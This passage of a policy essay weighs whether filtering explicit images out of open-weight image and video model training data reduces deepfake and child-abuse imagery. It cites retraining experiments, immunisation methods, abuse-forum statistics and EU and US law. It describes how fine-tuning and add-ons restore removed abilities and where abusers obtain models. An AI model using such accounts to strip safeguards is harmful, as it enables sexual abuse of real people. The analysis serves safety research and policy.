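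The filter affected other ordinary pictures besides the playgrounds. When asked for a mother, the filtered models drew older women. The model trained on the larger collection also drew women and mothers more often as paintings or in other artificial styles. Filters with fewer false alarms removed some of these side effects but caused others. A standard measure of image quality showed almost none of these effects, so a developer who relied on such scores could miss the damage.

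The test is a limited guide to nudity filters. Its models came from much smaller projects than commercial ones, and its filter removed images of children, whereas most filtered releases remove nudity. Glasses also change only a face, so drawing unclothed bodies well may take more retraining than the stand-in did.

### Retraining after a perfect filter

A better detector would miss fewer pictures, but retraining could still undo the filtering. Creţu and colleagues imitated a perfect filter by testing Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Sprigatito, a catlike Pokémon character that could not have been in its training data because it first appeared in November 2022, after the model's release. None of their prompts produced the character. After they retrained the model on 200 pictures of it, 87 of 100 attempts to generate Sprigatito wearing glasses succeeded. The name contains "gatito", Spanish for "kitten",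 which might have helped the model, so they repeated the test with the letters scrambled and still got 85 successes.

A model that can already draw cats and cartoons can easily learn a single cartoon cat. Human bodies are harder because they vary far more and users notice mistakes in them. Projects have ranged from small add-ons for explicit content on FLUX.1 to Pony and Chroma, which were trained on millions of images but aimed to do much more than fill one gap. So t₁ depends partly on how good the generated images have to be.

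### What a small barrier can achieve

*Video Deepfake Abuse* says that enough retraining can always teach a filtered model to produce explicit content, but argues that filtering still makes misuse substantially harder because someone has to add the missing ability first. The paper compares this with online piracy, citing research that found legal sales rose by 11% to 14% when search engines removed links to pirated material. Determined people could still find pirated copies, but many others did not bother. The paper predicts a similar effect on sexual images of real people, since many of those who make them are teenagers with little technical skill.

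The piracy comparison fits model hubs better than filters. A search engine that removes links to pirated copies makes those copies harder to find, much as a hub does when it deletes an add-on. A developer's filter stops unskilled users only until a skilled user publishes an add-on that restores what the filter removed.

But Stable Diffusion 2 suggests that people may not make those add-ons even when they could. Retraining took 16 minutes in Creţu's test, but the test didn't measure how many people would choose to do it. A filter can drive people to an easier model even if they could undo the filter quickly.

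### Building models that resist retraining

The strongest evidence that filtering can withstand retraining comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without texts on biology that could be used to make weapons. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such material. Models with safeguards added after training resisted less than a tenth as much. The filtering did not measurably harm the models' other abilities.

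Even so, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of each model's original 550 billion training tokens. The result shows that filtering can withstand retraining by someone with a modest budget, but not that it would withstand a company willing to repeat much of the training.

The results may differ from those of the image experiments because dangerous biology consists of many separate facts, whereas Sprigatito is a single character with a consistent appearance. Learning to draw nudity well probably falls in between. The filter for the image models also left many pictures of children in the data. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Image models that copy from reference pictures might have a similar weakness, but neither study tested this.

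Training a finished model to suppress a subject costs much less than training a new one on filtered data, but users can often undo the suppression quickly. *GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Stable Diffusion from which an earlier method had erased Van Gogh's style, and retraining brought the style back within 100 steps.

Users may even undo such safeguards by accident. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report in *Erased but Recoverable* that erased subjects can return when people train a model on something unrelated. They traced part of the problem to certain attention heads, the components that relate parts of a picture to one another and to the prompt. Some of these heads tend to return to their original behaviour during retraining. The researchers' method leaves them unchanged and erases the subject elsewhere in the network, which they report made the erasure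 last better through several kinds of retraining. They worked with Stable Diffusion, but the same question arises for FLUX.2 because Black Forest Labs also relies partly on later training to suppress abusive content.

Other researchers try to make a model bad at learning a particular subject, an approach they call immunisation. Zheng and Yeh's *IMMA* (2023) was an early attempt. According to Abdalla and colleagues, it blocked harmful retraining but also damaged the model's ability to draw and learn harmless subjects.

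Their own method, GIFT, alternates between two kinds of training. One preserves the model's performance on ordinary pictures. The other uses unwanted pictures and adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

L = −E + β · N

E is the network's error on the unwanted pictures, so a smaller L means a larger error. N measures how far the network's internal signals for those pictures are from random noise, and β sets the weight given to N. Increasing the error alone could leave information inside the network that retraining could use to recover the subject. The second term is meant to destroy that information.

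*Video Deepfake Abuse* describes this method as resisting up to 2,500 steps of retraining on explicit content. The researchers showed no results beyond that point, and they presented sample pictures instead of measuring how often the retraining failed. They used only 40 explicit images, split between the defence and the test. At the speed of Creţu's retraining, 2,500 steps would take about eight minutes, although the amount of work in a step can vary between experiments.

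The method held up less well in tests with artists' styles. It completely blocked Van Gogh's style for about 600 steps. After that, the model could imitate its training pictures but could not apply the style to a new subject. Abdalla and colleagues say GIFT handles only one subject at a time and does not guarantee immunity. They did not report a test against someone with thousands of pictures and several days, a modest effort by the standards of projects like Pony.

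### Wan's one-sentence filter

Alibaba released Wan, an open-weight video model, in 2025. Its technical report, as quoted in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, mentions filtering in a single sentence, where Alibaba describes working to "filter inappropriate content based on computed NSFW scores in all training data". The report gives no cut-off score and no estimate of how much explicit material the filter missed.

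*Video Deepfake Abuse* searched for derivatives of ten open-weight video model families on Civitai and an archive site. The table shows six of these families' shares of the explicit results and of all other results.

| Model family | What the developer reported about filtering explicit training data | Share of explicit results | Share of other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan | One sentence | 61.96% | 41.20% |
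| HunyuanVideo | Nothing | 15.85% | 23.67% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | Nothing | 7.81% | 8.80% |
| LTX-Video | Nothing | 5.85% | 2.51% |
| Mochi 1 | Nothing | 0.70% | 13.60% |
| CogVideoX | Unspecified filtering, mentioned in an email | 0.69% | 0.80% |

Wan was the most popular family for both kinds of content, and its lead was larger for explicit content. The figures count search results, not downloads, and do not mean that 62% of Wan's derivatives were explicit. How far Wan's use leans towards explicit material depends on the measure. On Reddit, Wan accounted for 40% of results in explicit communities and 16% in the others. Among videos posted on Civitai, it accounted for 94% of the explicit ones and 91% of the rest.

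Developers' statements about filtering were a poor guide to which models people used for explicit content. People favoured Wan for explicit content even though its developer reported a filter. Mochi 1, whose developer reported no filter, made up a much smaller share of explicit results than of other results.

One reason is that "filtered" has no fixed meaning, as the very different cut-offs for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 showed. Even a seemingly accurate filter can miss a lot of explicit material. If a developer has a billion training clips and 3% are explicit, a detector that catches 94% of those removes 28.2 million and leaves 1.8 million, and the developer can still truthfully report having filtered the data.

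Wan's popularity for explicit content could mean that its filter was weak or that users undid a strict filter by retraining the model. *Video Deepfake Abuse* suggests that the filter was weak. Readers could tell which explanation is right only if Alibaba published the filter's cut-off and test results for the model before and after retraining. Alibaba did not reply to the researchers' questions, and none of the ten developers reported testing how well their safeguards withstood retraining.

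### Which models people used for abuse

Counts of derivatives show what people built, but not which models they used to make abusive images. Cui and colleagues studied sexual images of real people on one forum from 27 January to 8 March 2026. They identified 15,902 images and 8,203 videos, and more than half of these files showed people who were not public figures.

They traced 42.4% of the fully generated images to SDXL and earlier Stable Diffusion models, and 15.3% to FLUX. Wan accounted for 66.5% of the videos. The image figures exclude 2,363 photographs that someone had only partly altered with AI, because the detector often misclassified these as real.

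The figures depend on a commercial detector that ranks the models most likely to have made a picture. Cui and colleagues used the model ranked first for each image and, for each video, the model ranked first most often across five frames. They give no error rate for these attributions. The detector could confuse related models or misattribute pictures from a model it cannot identify. The results also don't separate Stable Diffusion 1 from Stable Diffusion 2, or FLUX.1 from the more heavily filtered FLUX.2.

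Of the 4,216 derivative models that forum members shared, 35.9% were built on SDXL and 29.5% on FLUX, which gives some support to the ranking of image models. These figures do not rely on the detector, but they count shared models, which people did not necessarily use.

Sharing also meant that most people on the forum did not need to retrain anything. Publishers described 1,451 of the derivatives as explicit. The original hubs had deleted most of these at least once, but nearly all were available through one archive.

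Many members could ask someone else for an image instead of running a model themselves. The researchers counted 16,876 requests, and 61 accounts had posted about a fifth of all the abusive material. A filter that most people could not undo would therefore do little if these few could undo it. However, the researchers could match replies to only 22.6% of requests. They probably missed some replies, but the low figure suggests that the time and willingness of the people making the images limited how many they produced. A filter that took more of their time could reduce that number, unless they already had another model that worked.

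## Does a filtered release reduce harm overall?

A filter prevents abuse only to the extent that it leaves would-be abusers with worse options. Some will move to another model, some will retrain the filtered one or use an add-on with the same effect, and some will give up. Nobody has counted how many do each, but simple arithmetic shows which numbers matter most. It also shows why a filter that prevents little of the abuse done with a model can still prevent most of the abuse that the release would have added.

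### What share of the harm a filter prevents

Take everyone who would have misused an unfiltered release, and count the harm they would have done with it as 1. The developer filters the model instead. A share d of these people moves to another model that serves them r times as well, a share s retrains the filtered model, and the rest give up. If harm is proportional to how well a model serves them, the share of harm prevented is

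P = 1 − d·r − s

With the invented values d = 0.8, r = 0.9 and s = 0.1, the filter prevents 1 − 0.72 − 0.1 = 0.18, or 18%, of the harm. Ten of those percentage points come from the 10% of people who give up, and the other eight come from people who use a slightly worse model instead.

As the alternatives improve, r rises. So does d, because switching becomes more attractive than retraining or giving up. All the numbers in this table are invented.

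| Alternatives | Switch (d) | How well the alternative serves them (r) | Retrain (s) | Give up | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 50% |
| Fair | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 38% |
| Good | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 18% |
| Equal | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 3% |

A filter could prevent half of the harm on release day and almost none two years later, even if the model does not change.

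Filters in open-weight models do not affect alternatives that run on a company's own servers, such as xAI's Grok. *Video Deepfake Abuse* reports that in January 2026 people used Grok to make up to 7,751 sexualised images in an hour.

The formula also treats everyone as equally harmful, which is unrealistic. On the forum that Cui and colleagues studied, 61 accounts had posted about a fifth of the abusive material. Suppose that 90 people would make one image each and 10 people would make 21 each. A filter that stops the 90 but not the 10 deters 90% of the offenders but prevents only 30% of the images. The variables d and s should therefore be shares of harm rather than of people. The most prolific offenders are probably also the most likely to switch or retrain.

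### What the evidence says about each number

The retraining share, s, seems to have been small for Stable Diffusion 2. Civitai had only 186 explicit derivatives of it, though that count excludes private retraining. Experiments on the speed of retraining do not show how many people do it.

Indirect evidence suggests that r is often high. In Stability AI's own comparison, version 1.5's pictures did slightly better than version 2.1's, so people who stayed with the older model gave up little. In early 2026, Cui and colleagues still traced more of the forum's fully generated images to SDXL and earlier Stable Diffusion models than to FLUX, even though FLUX was newer and produced better images. A model from 2022 or 2023 is evidently good enough for many of the people who make such images. But nobody has measured r directly, which would require testing how well different models produce abusive images.

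The switching share, d, is no better known. Makers of restricted add-ons clearly favoured Z-Image over FLUX.2, but hub counts do not show whether individual makers switched, and makers are a small, skilled minority of users.

When r is close to 1, the formula reduces to a simple rule, because people who switch then do as much harm as they would have done anyway:

P ≈ 1 − d − s

The right-hand side is the share who give up. The better the alternatives, the more the case for filtering depends on this number. No study reports it, and people who give up leave no trace on a hub. A survey of offenders might produce a rough estimate, though they would have reasons to lie.

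### The argument that filtering is futile

Tech Policy Press' *The US Senate's Passage of the Take It Down Act Is Progress* argues that copies of models adapted for intimate imagery already circulate, so acting against a single model "will have little effect on the broader ecosystem of AI tools". In the formula, this would put d and r both close to 1. That fairly described still images in November 2022, when Stable Diffusion 2 came out and many people already had version 1 on their computers.

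In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reject it. They say it gives every company an excuse not to filter. If each of ten developers decides that the other nine have made filtering pointless, none of them filters, and the belief becomes true. If all ten filtered, the best unrestricted alternative would be an older model, r would be lower, and each filter would prevent more harm.

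They also argue that early releases have lasting effects. LAION published its 5-billion-image collection in March 2022. Researchers found images of child sexual abuse in it in December 2023, and LAION released a cleaned version in August 2024. By then developers had trained many models on the original, and people still use them. This is a good reason to be careful with a new kind of model, such as the video generators the paper is mainly about, because r can never fall below the level set by the first good unrestricted one. It is a weaker reason to filter the next still-image model, because that level is already high.

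### Added risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), proposes judging an open release by its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what existing technology, including closed models, already makes possible.

In the invented example, a filtered release causes slightly more harm than no release. Suppose the developer had released nothing, and the people who would have retrained the filtered model had switched to the alternative instead. Then 90% of the would-be abusers would have used a model that served them 0.9 times as well, and the harm would have been 0.81. An unfiltered release raises the harm to 1, an increase of 0.19. A filtered release raises it to 0.72 + 0.1 = 0.82, an increase of only 0.01. The filter therefore prevents 18% of the total harm under an unfiltered release, but about 95% of the harm that the release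 would have added.

A developer deciding how to publish its own model has more reason to look at the 0.19 than at the 0.82 that remains, because nearly all of the 0.82 would exist even if the company had never released anything. People who call filtering futile are looking at the 0.82. The same reasoning shows a limit to what filtering can achieve. If the alternative were just as good and everyone would have used it, an unfiltered release would add no harm, so a filter would have none to prevent.

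Open releases probably added the most risk in 2022. OpenAI had released DALL·E 2 that April with several layers of safeguards and kept the model on its own servers. *Video Deepfake Abuse* found no evidence that anyone had used it on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people. Stable Diffusion then gave people a capable model they could run and alter at home. In the United States, reports involving generative AI to the national hotline for child exploitation rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. Those reports also cover material such as written grooming guides and do not identify the models used, so they indicate the scale of the problem but not how much any one release contributed.

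### Does the comparison with piracy hold?

Kamachee and colleagues respond to the futility argument mainly by arguing that small obstacles deter casual and young offenders, much as they deter casual pirates. Besides the research on legal sales, they cite Danaher (2017), who found that people turned to legal sources more often when search engines merely ranked pirate sites lower.

Someone who pirates films has to search again for each one, whereas someone who downloads an image model once can make pictures with it indefinitely. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of failing, someone who tries once for each of 20 films will miss about 10 of them, but someone who tries up to five times to get one image model has only a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of ending up without it. In practice, a person without a suitable graphics card may fail every time, and someone who fails once may not try again. Still,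 an obstacle that people have to overcome only once must block a much larger share of attempts to have the same effect.

Another difference is that a frustrated pirate can rent the film, but nobody legally sells sexual pictures of a classmate who has not agreed to them. Researchers measured the move from piracy to legal sources. When people meet an obstacle to making sexual pictures, some may lose interest or settle for pictures of imaginary adults, while others will keep looking, and we cannot infer the proportions from film sales.

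Most people also use search engines to find things online, whereas a filter covers only one of many models. The comparison would be closer if one search engine removed its links while its competitors kept theirs.

The argument works better for people who do not have a model yet. There are new teenagers every year, and they cannot use a checkpoint that someone else has saved unless that person shares it. But many young offenders never handle a model themselves, and instead use websites and apps that make the images for them. *Video Deepfake Abuse* cites research by the analysis firm Graphika, which found that 34 such services had more than 24 million visitors in September 2023. Users have to return to a service for every picture, and often pay for it, so removing links to these services or cutting off their payments creates the kind of repeated obstacle that worked against piracy.

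A filter in a base model affects those visitors only through the service's operator, who has the money, skill and commercial reason to undo it and needs to do so only once to serve them all. The filter may make the service somewhat worse or more expensive, but it does not make the service any harder for a 15-year-old with a phone to use.

People who want to run a model themselves need less skill than they used to. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* notes that there are now tutorials for people with little technical knowledge, and web services that adapt a model to a particular person with one click. The remaining effort may still deter some people, but the piracy studies are better evidence for acting against apps and services than for filtering base models.

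### What filtering costs everyone else

Most people who use an image model harm nobody, and the formula leaves them out. If H is the total harm that people would have done with the unfiltered release, the net benefit of filtering is roughly

B = H·P − L − Q − E

L is the loss to ordinary users who leave, Q is the loss to those who stay and get worse pictures, and E is the extra harm if the community works on unrestricted models instead. The equation is only a checklist, since there is no agreed way to compare a badly drawn hand with the harm to someone whose face appears in pornography.

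Many users could leave when a model is filtered, and their departure may account for part of the 81-fold fall in non-explicit derivatives with Stable Diffusion 2. They may not come back even for a better model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes how adapting a model becomes cheaper over time for a company that builds an application on it, which makes the company reluctant to switch. Hobbyists who have collected add-ons for an unrestricted model are in a similar position.

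Whether a filtered release reduces harm overall depends on how much the developer removes. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* describes an extreme case in which Nichol and colleagues removed all pictures of people from a model's training data and could then no longer get the model to draw people. This stops direct misuse, but hardly anyone would choose such a model for general work. A narrow nudity filter does much less damage to the model, and OpenAI's experiment with filtered data suggests that developers can correct part of it. Nobody has measured how much damage remains in a commercial model.

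E has received the least attention, and it could in principle outweigh the benefit. Suppose hobbyists dislike the filter in the earlier example and work on an unrestricted model instead, raising r from 0.9 to 0.95. The share of harm prevented falls from 18% to 14%. Everyone who was already misusing the unrestricted model now has a better tool too. If they outnumber the people who would have misused the new release five to one, they do an extra 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 units of harm. The filter prevents only 0.14 units, so total harm rises.

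These numbers are invented too, and the real effect may be close to zero. Few people built on Chroma, and the makers of Pony and Illustrious may not have been reacting to a filter. Estimating E would require knowing what these people would have made if Stability AI had released a different model.

The equation also omits some benefits of filtering. Ordinary users see less nudity they did not ask for. *Video Deepfake Abuse* points out that some training collections contain nude pictures obtained without consent. Removing those pictures respects the people in them, whatever users do next. Neither benefit shrinks when a rival releases a better unrestricted model.

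### Lawful adult and artistic use

Artists who draw nudes, and adults who make erotic pictures of imaginary people, object that a filter restricts them because of other people's crimes. Kamachee and colleagues partly agree. They say that a model needs the same or very similar abilities to make consensual sexual content as to make abusive content, and that some countries' laws would probably protect consensual "nudification" as free expression. They suggest that anyone who builds models for such uses should train them on pictures from people who have agreed to it.

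Lawful users can keep using the older, unrestricted models, but so can the people the filter is meant to stop, which weakens the case for the filter. The better the alternatives to the filtered model, the less the filter burdens lawful users and the less it prevents abuse.

A developer can restrict abusive users more than lawful ones only where the two groups behave differently. Someone who draws imaginary adults may be willing to use a hosted service that checks ages and refuses pictures of real people, but someone who wants sexual pictures of a neighbour will avoid it. Filtering nudity out of the open weights, combined with such a service, would therefore restrict lawful users less than abusive ones. Lawful users would still lose the privacy and control that lead many people to run a model at home.

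Developers could instead leave children out of the training data, which would avoid restricting these adult users. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* reports that child-safety organisations recommend removing children from datasets that include adult sexual content, and that OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow the organisations' recommendations. But this approach would restrict people who want family pictures, and it would not help adult victims.

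### How a weak safety rule can backfire

*Fine-Tuning Games* (2023) models the bargaining between a company that makes a general-purpose model and the companies that specialise it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) adds a regulator and finds that a safety rule can make the finished product less safe.

In the simplest version, a developer raises a model's safety from 0 to b₀, at a cost of b₀². A second company, the adapter, raises it further to b₁, at a cost of (b₁ − b₀)². The product then earns b₁, which the two companies share. If they share it equally, each gets half of the revenue from any safety it adds, so each maximizes its profit by adding 0.25. The product ends up with a safety of 0.50, and each company makes a profit of 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

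If the law now requires the adapter, but not the developer, to reach a safety level of at least 0.49, the developer can spend nothing on safety and leave it all to the adapter. Reaching 0.49 on its own costs the adapter 0.2401, just under its revenue of 0.245, so it stays in business with almost no profit. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, but the product's safety falls to 0.49, lower than it was without the law.

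Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get part of the revenue, some weak rule of this kind backfires. They also show that a stronger rule for both companies can help everyone. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies could not have relied on a promise to reach these levels, because once the developer had invested 0.5, the adapter would have made more money by stopping at 0.75.

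For image models, this is a warning against putting all legal responsibility on hubs and apps. If the law requires safeguards only from them, and only weak ones, developers have a reason to cut back on their own safeguards. But this conclusion depends on the assumptions that adapters never reduce safety and that they share their revenue with the developer. A company that pays to use FLUX.2 in a commercial service fits these assumptions fairly well. A hobbyist who retrains a model to restore nudity fits neither, because they lower the model's safety on purpose and usually pay the developer nothing.

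Developers can also stop publishing weights, an option this game leaves out. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) analyses how developers choose a level of openness when the law sets an openness threshold and a penalty. Heavy liability for open-weight image models might lead some companies to filter more carefully and others to keep their models on their own servers. In the second case, lawful users would lose much more than the ability to generate nude images.

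### The European ban

The European Union's ban on "nudification" systems began to apply on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that produce realistic sexual or intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or sexual abuse material involving children. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the ban's text.

The ban applies to companies that supply a system if its purpose is to produce such material. It also applies if people can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material "without requiring significant technical modification" and the supplier has not taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent this. A general-purpose image model without effective safeguards could meet the second condition.

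The ban less clearly covers a developer who only publishes weights. It applies to AI systems, and the EU's AI Act treats a model as a component of a system, so a file of weights without an interface may not be covered. But the lawmakers evidently had open releases in mind. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which gives the official reasons for each change, lists "data cleaning" and training a model to refuse requests as possible safeguards. It also states that what counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on whether the release was open-source. Courts use these reasons to interpret the law but are not bound by them.

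Much will depend on the meaning of "significant technical modification". If it includes retraining a model or loading an add-on made for the purpose, a developer who filters the data properly has probably done enough, and responsibility passes to whoever supplies the altered version. The filter would then protect the developer legally even though users could undo it in minutes. If loading a ready-made add-on does not count as significant, the developer would need safeguards that withstand it, and researchers have not yet shown how to build those reliably. Under the official reasons, safeguards should match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of abuse, which gives developers a reason to test their filters and publish the results.

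AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), written before the law passed, argued that open-source developers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when others misuse their models. The final text partly matches that position.

ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) reports that fines for violating the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small firms. The ban covers developers anywhere in the world who supply the EU market. But when the European Parliament voted in June, only eight member states had named the authorities that would enforce it.

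The ban does not cover nude pictures of imaginary adults, or artistic nudes that do not realistically show an identifiable person, so developers can legally publish models that draw them. But removing nudity altogether may be the simplest way to show that a model cannot make sexual pictures of real people, so the law could still make lawful uses harder even though it is carefully written to protect them.

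The law could make the alternatives to a filtered model worse by pushing all developers to filter at the same time, which no single company can do. If this lowered r from 0.9 to 0.6 in the first example, the same filter would prevent 42% of the harm instead of 18%, even if nobody switched less or retrained more. However, the law can affect only new models. People still have the old ones, which keep r high for still images. The effect could be larger for video, where each new generation is clearly better than what people have already downloaded.

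### American laws

The Arkansas General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Deepfake Visual Material of a Sexual Nature* (2025), known as Act 827, lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of image-generation technology that someone used to make an illegal sexual deepfake. The image must come wholly or substantially from a system that works from prompts, and the developer must have lacked "reasonable safeguards". The act makes no exception for open-weight models, so it appears to cover their developers. It does not define reasonable safeguards or address what happens when someone removes them.

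The Act also lets injured people bring their own claims against the developer, and this part contains no condition about safeguards. Under a literal reading, a developer who filtered carefully could lose such a case as easily as one who did not. Filtering would still reduce the number of victims who might sue, but it would give the developer no defence against those who did. A court might read a safeguards condition into this part. If not, the Act gives developers less reason to filter than it would if it protected careful developers from private claims, and more reason to withhold their weights.

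The US federal *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) punishes people who knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including realistic fakes, with up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. It also punishes threats to publish them. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. The Act places no duty on developers of open or closed models. A hub that displays users' pictures may have to take down an image, but the Act does not require it to remove the add-on that produced the image.

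The penalty therefore gives developers no new reason to filter. Displacement does not weaken it, because it applies equally whether a person made the picture with a filtered model, a retrained one or a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 2022. But it does not cover someone who makes such pictures and keeps them private, and it depends on the victim finding out that a picture exists.
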